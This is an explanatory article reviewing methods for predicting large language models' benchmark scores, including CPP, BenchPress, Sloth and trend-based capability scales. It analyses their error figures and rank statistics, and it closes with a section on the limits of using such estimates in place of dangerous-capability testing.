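Scores on reasoning and coding tests are harder to extrapolate because they can rise abruptly as models grow. Zhang and colleagues argue that collaborative prediction should still work well, since the predictor can learn from other families whose larger models have already made the jump. They tested four models on GSM8K, HumanEval, the difficult BIG-bench tasks known as BIG-Bench Hard, and MBPP, a set of short programming problems. They gave the predictor the scores of smaller models from the same family and two seed scores from other kinds of tests.

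The paper describes CPP's squared error as comparable to the scaling law's. Zhang and colleagues summarized the same experiment on their conference slides as "CPP better than SL". The paper's wording is safer because four models and four benchmarks allow at most 16 predictions, and the scaling law had the weaknesses described above.

Predicting scores on a benchmark for which no model has a score was harder still. The researchers tried this with four benchmarks, then again after revealing two models' scores on each one. The two scores reduced the squared error on HumanEval from 0.124 to 0.076, equivalent to typical misses of 35 and 28 points. Predictions for BIG-Bench Hard improved the most, from 0.071 to 0.007, or from 27 points to 9. The error fell from 0.022 to 0.018 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and from 0.034 to 0.025 on HellaSwag.

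Zhang and colleagues call this reliable generalization, which is hard to accept for HumanEval, where a miss of 35 points could make a mediocre programming model look excellent. HellaSwag may not have been entirely new to the predictor. The hidden column held scores for the version with ten solved examples, but the table has another column for the version with none, and the researchers don't say whether they hid both.

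"Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models" recommends alternating between testing and predicting, by running a couple of tests that take little compute, updating the predictions, and then deciding what to run next. The large gain on BIG-Bench Hard supports this advice, but for Gemma 7B, adding two results made the predictions worse.

### What the rank figures measure

Zhang and colleagues also report ranks, arguing that users often care more about a model's position than its exact score. They say the method can predict the range in which a developer's model will rank on a test. However, they don't specify in the paper or the slides which scores they ranked against each other. They could have ranked all models on one benchmark, all benchmarks for one model, or only the hidden scores.

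The length of the list makes a great difference. With $n$ items there are $n^2$ possible pairs of true and predicted rank. In $n$ of them the ranks are equal, in $2(n-1)$ they differ by one, and in $2(n-2)$ they differ by two. Someone who guesses ranks at random will therefore land within two places with probability

$$\frac{n + 2(n-1) + 2(n-2)}{n^2} = \frac{5n-6}{n^2}$$

| Items in the list | Exact rank by chance | Within two ranks by chance |
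|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 76% |
| 7 | 14% | 59% |
| 16 | 6% | 29% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 12% |

The CPP table averages about 16 scores per model and 40 per benchmark. Predicting 84% of ranks to within two places would be far better than guessing in a list of 40, but only slightly better than guessing in a list of five.

The results for the large models suggest that the ranks came from short lists. Without seed scores, all of Yi 9B's predicted ranks were within two places of the truth, although its predicted scores were off by 14.7 points on average. In a ranking of 40 models, an error that large would usually move a model past more than two others. For Yi 9B, 44.4% of the predicted ranks were exactly right, which is four out of nine, so there were probably nine predictions. If the researchers ranked those nine scores against each other, the ranks show which tests Yi 9B does best on, but not whether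 it beats another model.

A pilot experiment suggests the opposite. Before building their own table, Zhang and colleagues tried matrix factorization on a HELM leaderboard with 68 models, 16 benchmarks and 82.5% of the scores filled in. They hid half the scores, about seven per model, and predicted 10% of ranks exactly and 39% to within two places. Random guessing would do better on both measures in lists of seven, so the pilot's ranks probably come from longer lists, such as all the models on a benchmark, where the same figures would be well above chance.

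The rise from 39% in the pilot to 84% in the main test doesn't necessarily mean that predictions improved, because the two experiments may have used different kinds of ranking. The main test also hid 5% of the scores, compared with half in the pilot. Until the ranking procedure is clear, the errors in points are better evidence of CPP's accuracy.

### The limitations the researchers name

One of the two data limitations that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is that each cell of the table holds only one score. They suggest adding the test set-up as a further dimension. With four set-ups per benchmark, the present 1,170 scores would fill only 14% of the cells, and their own experiment found much larger errors at that density. Results under one set-up would help predict results under another, which might make up for some of the lost accuracy.

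They also warn that mistakes in published scores carry over into the predictions. They suggest that users test some models themselves and add the results, using shortened benchmarks to keep the cost down. Users could also use these results to check the predictor on their own model. For example, someone who runs five tests can enter two as seed scores and compare the predictions for the other three with the real results.

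## Predicting newly released and future models

A forecaster may want to predict one missing score for a model already tested on many benchmarks, all the scores of a newly released model, or the scores of a model that hasn't been trained yet. CPP's average error was twice as large for large models with no known scores as for individual missing scores. Later methods predict individual missing scores quite accurately and give useful estimates for new models once a few of their scores are known, but untrained models still require other methods.

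### Filling gaps with BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research call their predictor BenchPress. Much of their raw table had too few scores to learn from, so they kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. That left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the table. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and most reason at length before answering.

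BenchPress begins by converting each percentage score to a logit, so a rise from 95 to 98 counts for more than a rise from 50 to 53. It then standardizes each benchmark's column by subtracting the column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of 1 now means one standard deviation better than the average model, whether the test is easy or hard. With $x_{mb}$ as the standardized score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, the prediction is

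$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_m - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_b - \bar{x}) + u_m^{\top} v_b$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of all known values, and $\bar{x}_m$ and $\bar{x}_b$ are the averages for the model and the benchmark. The terms in brackets adjust for the model's general strength and the benchmark's general level. Standardizing has already brought the column averages to zero, so the method mostly restores the benchmark's level at the end, when it reverses the scaling and the logit.

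The last term is a matrix factorization with two latent factors for each model and each benchmark. It describes only what the offsets miss, such as a model being worse at coding than its general level suggests. Fitting alternates between solving for the models' factors with the benchmarks' factors fixed and doing the reverse. A penalty keeps the factors small.

Suppose the scores on a coding test have a mean logit of −1, which corresponds to a score of 27, and a standard deviation of 1.2. A model averages 1.0 standard deviation above the mean on its other tests, and the latent factors subtract 0.2 because it is weak at coding. Its predicted logit is −1 + 0.8 × 1.2 = −0.04, or a score of 49.

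To compare this method with others, the researchers hid half of each model's known scores at random, predicted them from the rest of the table, and repeated this 30 times:

| Method | Median absolute error, in points | Share of hidden scores predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 10.0 | 100% |
| Benchmark average, adjusted for the model's general strength | 8.2 | 100% |
| Probabilistic matrix factorization | 8.2 | 100% |
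| Soft-Impute | 5.1 | 100% |
| Regression on similar benchmarks | 4.7 | 79% |
| BenchPress | 4.6 | 100% |

The adjusted average uses raw scores, while the other methods use logits. With other transformations, probabilistic factorization had errors of up to 9.6 points. Like BenchPress, it penalizes large factors, but it has no offsets. Soft-Impute, which repeatedly fills the gaps in the table and simplifies the completed table, was nearly as accurate as BenchPress even though it has no separate offsets either, so the fitting procedure also matters.

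A small neural network also did worse than BenchPress, with a median percentage error of at least 9.6%, compared with 7.8% for BenchPress. Its design differs from CPP's network, but the result fits Rendle and colleagues' warning about small datasets. BenchPress's 4.6 points can't be compared directly with CPP's 7.9, which is a mean and so more sensitive to large errors.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.5 to estimate the hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the real names of models and benchmarks and 4.7 points without them. The names may have helped it recall published results, so 4.7 is the fairer comparison.

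BenchPress has remained accurate on other tables. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, its error was 4.4 points. On a table built from HELM, its error was 2.9 points, but guessing each benchmark's median gave an error of 4.1. On Every Eval Ever, a larger public collection, its error was also 2.9 points, compared with 7.0 for guessing the median.

The predictions also preserve most rankings. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress put them in the right order 92% of the time. Across all pairs without exact ties, it did so 84% of the time.

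### Completing the scorecard of a new model

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores, and predicted the others. The median error was 9.20 points with one revealed score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

These figures count every revealed score as a prediction with zero error, which flatters the larger seed sets. The effect is strongest for models with few published scores:

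| Model | Published scores | Error with 1 seed score | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

With ten of Grok 3 Beta's 21 scores revealed, ten of the errors are zero, so the median can't be larger than the smallest error on the other 11 scores. The zeros affect the median much less for the three models with more than 60 scores. Their errors with ten seed scores are between 4 and 6 points, which is a more realistic expectation than 2.57. Going from one seed score to five reduces the error by about 2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by much more for the third model.

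The test is also slightly easier than a real forecast because the cut-off applies to when models were released, not when they were scored. An older model's result on a newer benchmark can therefore still help the prediction.

Someone with a new model must also decide which tests to run. The researchers built a set step by step, each time adding the benchmark that most reduced the error across the table. The five selected were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). The error was 3.93 points with these five and 4.55 with a set of five cheaper tests. Both figures again count the revealed scores as having zero error, and the researchers chose the sets using the same scores they used to measure the error. They advise repeating the selection whenever the table changes.

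Another approach is to run the tests whose results are hardest to predict. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, did this for models that take both images and text. They ran 108 models on 176 datasets themselves, which avoids much of the disagreement between published scores. Their method uses probabilistic matrix factorization to generate hundreds of plausible values for each missing score, then prioritizes the tests whose values vary widely. This reduced prediction error much faster than choosing tests at random.

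Plain factorization beat the simple baselines when more than 10% of the scores were known, but did worse than guessing the average below that. Zhao and colleagues improved the results on sparse tables by adding facts about the models, such as which component processes the images. CPP's design factors use the same idea, which helps most when a model has few scores.

In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) took a more general approach. They trained MatrixFormer, a neural network with 78 million parameters, on over a million artificial tables with missing cells, so that it could complete a real table without further training. They tested it on a February 2026 version of the BenchPress table, holding out a tenth of the models at a time and revealing those models' scores on up to 15 chosen benchmarks.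 With 15 benchmarks, the root mean squared error was 0.91 standard deviations, compared with 1.18 for a standard regression method that did little better than guessing each benchmark's average. They didn't compare MatrixFormer with the BenchPress predictor. On a complete table of MMLU subject scores, the regression method was slightly more accurate than MatrixFormer.

### Which predictions to trust

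BenchPress's percentage error varied about 40-fold between models, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to any single prediction. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed parts of the table and predicted again. Errors rose when they removed the models or benchmarks whose scores most closely tracked those of the target. Errors also rose when the target model or benchmark had fewer known scores.

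BenchPress predicted the newest third of the models better when the researchers fitted it to the middle third than when they fitted it to the oldest third. Scores were harder to predict for weaker models than for strong ones, and for benchmarks with widely spread scores than for those on which most models score alike.

Removing all other models from the same developer had no clear effect, although the result narrowly missed the researchers' threshold on one of their two error measures. By contrast, model family was important in CPP's Shapley values. BenchPress seems to need a model with a similar pattern of scores, and that model can come from another company.

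The researchers estimated each prediction's likely error by combining these signals with the amount of disagreement between several prediction methods. Among the 20% of predictions with the lowest estimated error, the median error was 1.8 points. But across the table, the ranges meant to contain the true score 90% of the time were about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 60 would typically come with a range from about 46 to 74.

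### Why a table cannot forecast an untrained model

For a model with no scores, BenchPress can only predict the average score on each benchmark, which is a poor forecast for a model that its developer expects to beat all earlier ones.

CPP falls back on design factors such as parameter count, which is published for only 25 of the 84 models in the BenchPress table. A developer knows these factors for its own next model, but a predictor would have to learn their effects from competing models, and the developer doesn't know the factors for most of those.

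Future scores are also hard to predict on a benchmark where every existing model scores close to zero, because the small differences between models are mostly luck and the table contains almost no information about which abilities the test requires. Scores on such a benchmark can rise quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, which requires models to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that frontier models scored under 1% in March. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

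The rise from 1% to 70.3% is 5.5 logits. If the logits of the models tested in March had a standard deviation of 0.5, a predictor fitted to them would have had to place the new model 11 standard deviations above a score of 1%. High scores on other tests would not have justified that prediction, because no earlier results had shown how those scores related to success on ARC-AGI-3. Giving weak models hints, as van Adrichem and colleagues do, is one way to get a usable signal, but it requires rerunning the models on easier versions of the test.

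### Forecasting from smaller models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that observational scaling laws, which relate compute to a few general capabilities and those capabilities to each benchmark, are better than BenchPress for predicting a much stronger model from weaker ones. Their own tests measured how well each method fills gaps in a table of scores, and BenchPress did better. Observational scaling laws need nearly complete scores, so the researchers used the eight benchmarks with the most results and filled the remaining gaps with estimates. The median error was 5.9 points, against 4.6 for BenchPress. It rose to 12.2 when they instead filled the gaps in the whole table first.

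Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, adapted the idea to models that don't exist yet. Sloth assumes that a few skills determine a model's benchmark scores, and that size and training data determine the skills:

$$\theta_{ik} = \alpha_{ik} + \beta_{k1}\log s + \beta_{k2}\log t + \beta_{k3}\log s\,\log t$$

Here $\theta_{ik}$ is the level of skill $k$ in a model from family $i$, $s$ is its parameter count and $t$ is the number of training tokens. Only the starting level $\alpha_{ik}$ differs between families. The other coefficients are shared, so results from one small model are enough to estimate the starting level of a new family. If an 8-billion-parameter model is half a unit more skilled than the general formula predicts, Sloth adds the same half unit to its prediction for the 70-billion-parameter version. That adjustment will be wrong if the developer improves the training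 recipe between the two.

In tests on 12 benchmarks, Sloth was given only the smallest model in a family and had to predict the scores of the larger ones. It often beat formulas based on compute alone. It was also at least as accurate as a version that fitted each benchmark separately, which supports the idea that benchmarks depend on shared skills. Its main limitation is that it usually needs results from at least one model in the family.

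Developers who can train their own series of small models can use the more precise method in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025). Questions within one benchmark differ greatly in difficulty, so a single curve fits them badly. The method records how success on each question changes as models grow, groups questions with similar patterns, and fits a separate curve to each group. It then extrapolates the groups that follow a stable curve and uses them to estimate the score on the full benchmark. The paper reports an average error of 1.55% over eight benchmarks for a model with 70 billion parameters. This is far more accurate than anything achieved with public tables, but the result comes from a single large model, and outsiders with access only to published averages can't use the method.

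### Forecasting from a trend over time

A forecaster without access to small models can extrapolate the general rate of progress. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place all models and benchmarks on a common scale. The work comes from the research group Epoch AI and its collaborators. Each model gets a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$:

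$$S_{mb} \approx \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a logit back into a score. Two models can be compared on this scale even if they have no test in common, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. Researchers can then project the growth of capability over time without knowing the models' training compute.

For example, suppose a benchmark has difficulty 5 and steepness 1, and the best current models have capability 3, which gives them a score of 12%. If the best models gain 1.5 units a year, they will reach capability 6 in two years and score 73%. If progress is twice as fast, they will get there in one year. The scale can't place a benchmark on which every model scores zero, since the data give only a lower limit for its difficulty. A single capability number also ignores the specialized strengths that BenchPress describes with its latent factors.

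The rate of progress depends on more than compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and that public estimates of their compute have usually been too high.

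Kaplan can see training records that outsiders can't, but his figures come from one company. Ho and colleagues' outside estimate also shows algorithmic efficiency improving, by about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained two years from now with $10^{25}$ operations would perform like a model trained today with $3.6 \times 10^{26}$, so a forecast based on today's relation between compute and scores would be much too low.

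This is a serious problem for any compute-based law that combines old and new models. It affects Sloth and observational scaling laws less once a new family has released a small model, because that model's scores reveal part of the gain in efficiency. Compute still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A trend over time includes gains from both compute and efficiency, but its predictions will be wrong if growth in either speeds up or slows down.

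### Using estimates in safety evaluation

Developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks, before deciding how to release a model. The evidence is against replacing those tests with estimates, although doing so would save money.

A safety suite was the hardest benchmark in the BenchPress table to predict from any single other benchmark. Its strongest correlation was 0.62, with the programming test HumanEval, which accounts for about 38% of the variation in its scores. The median benchmark's strongest correlation was 0.97, although some of these correlations are based on as few as five models. One suite is limited evidence, and safety suites often measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Tests of dangerous capabilities may follow general ability more closely and be easier to predict.

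Even then, the errors are too large for decisions that depend on whether a score reaches a threshold. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more on a hacking test. If the estimate is 40 and the 90% range is 27 points wide, the true score could be above 50. The estimate would be least reliable for the first model to acquire a dangerous ability, since all earlier models would have scored near zero and the table would contain no similar model.

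Estimates can still help a safety team decide what to test first. A predicted score near the threshold, or one with a wide range, is a reason to run the real test early. A low prediction with a narrow range might justify running the test later, if some earlier models have scored well above zero.
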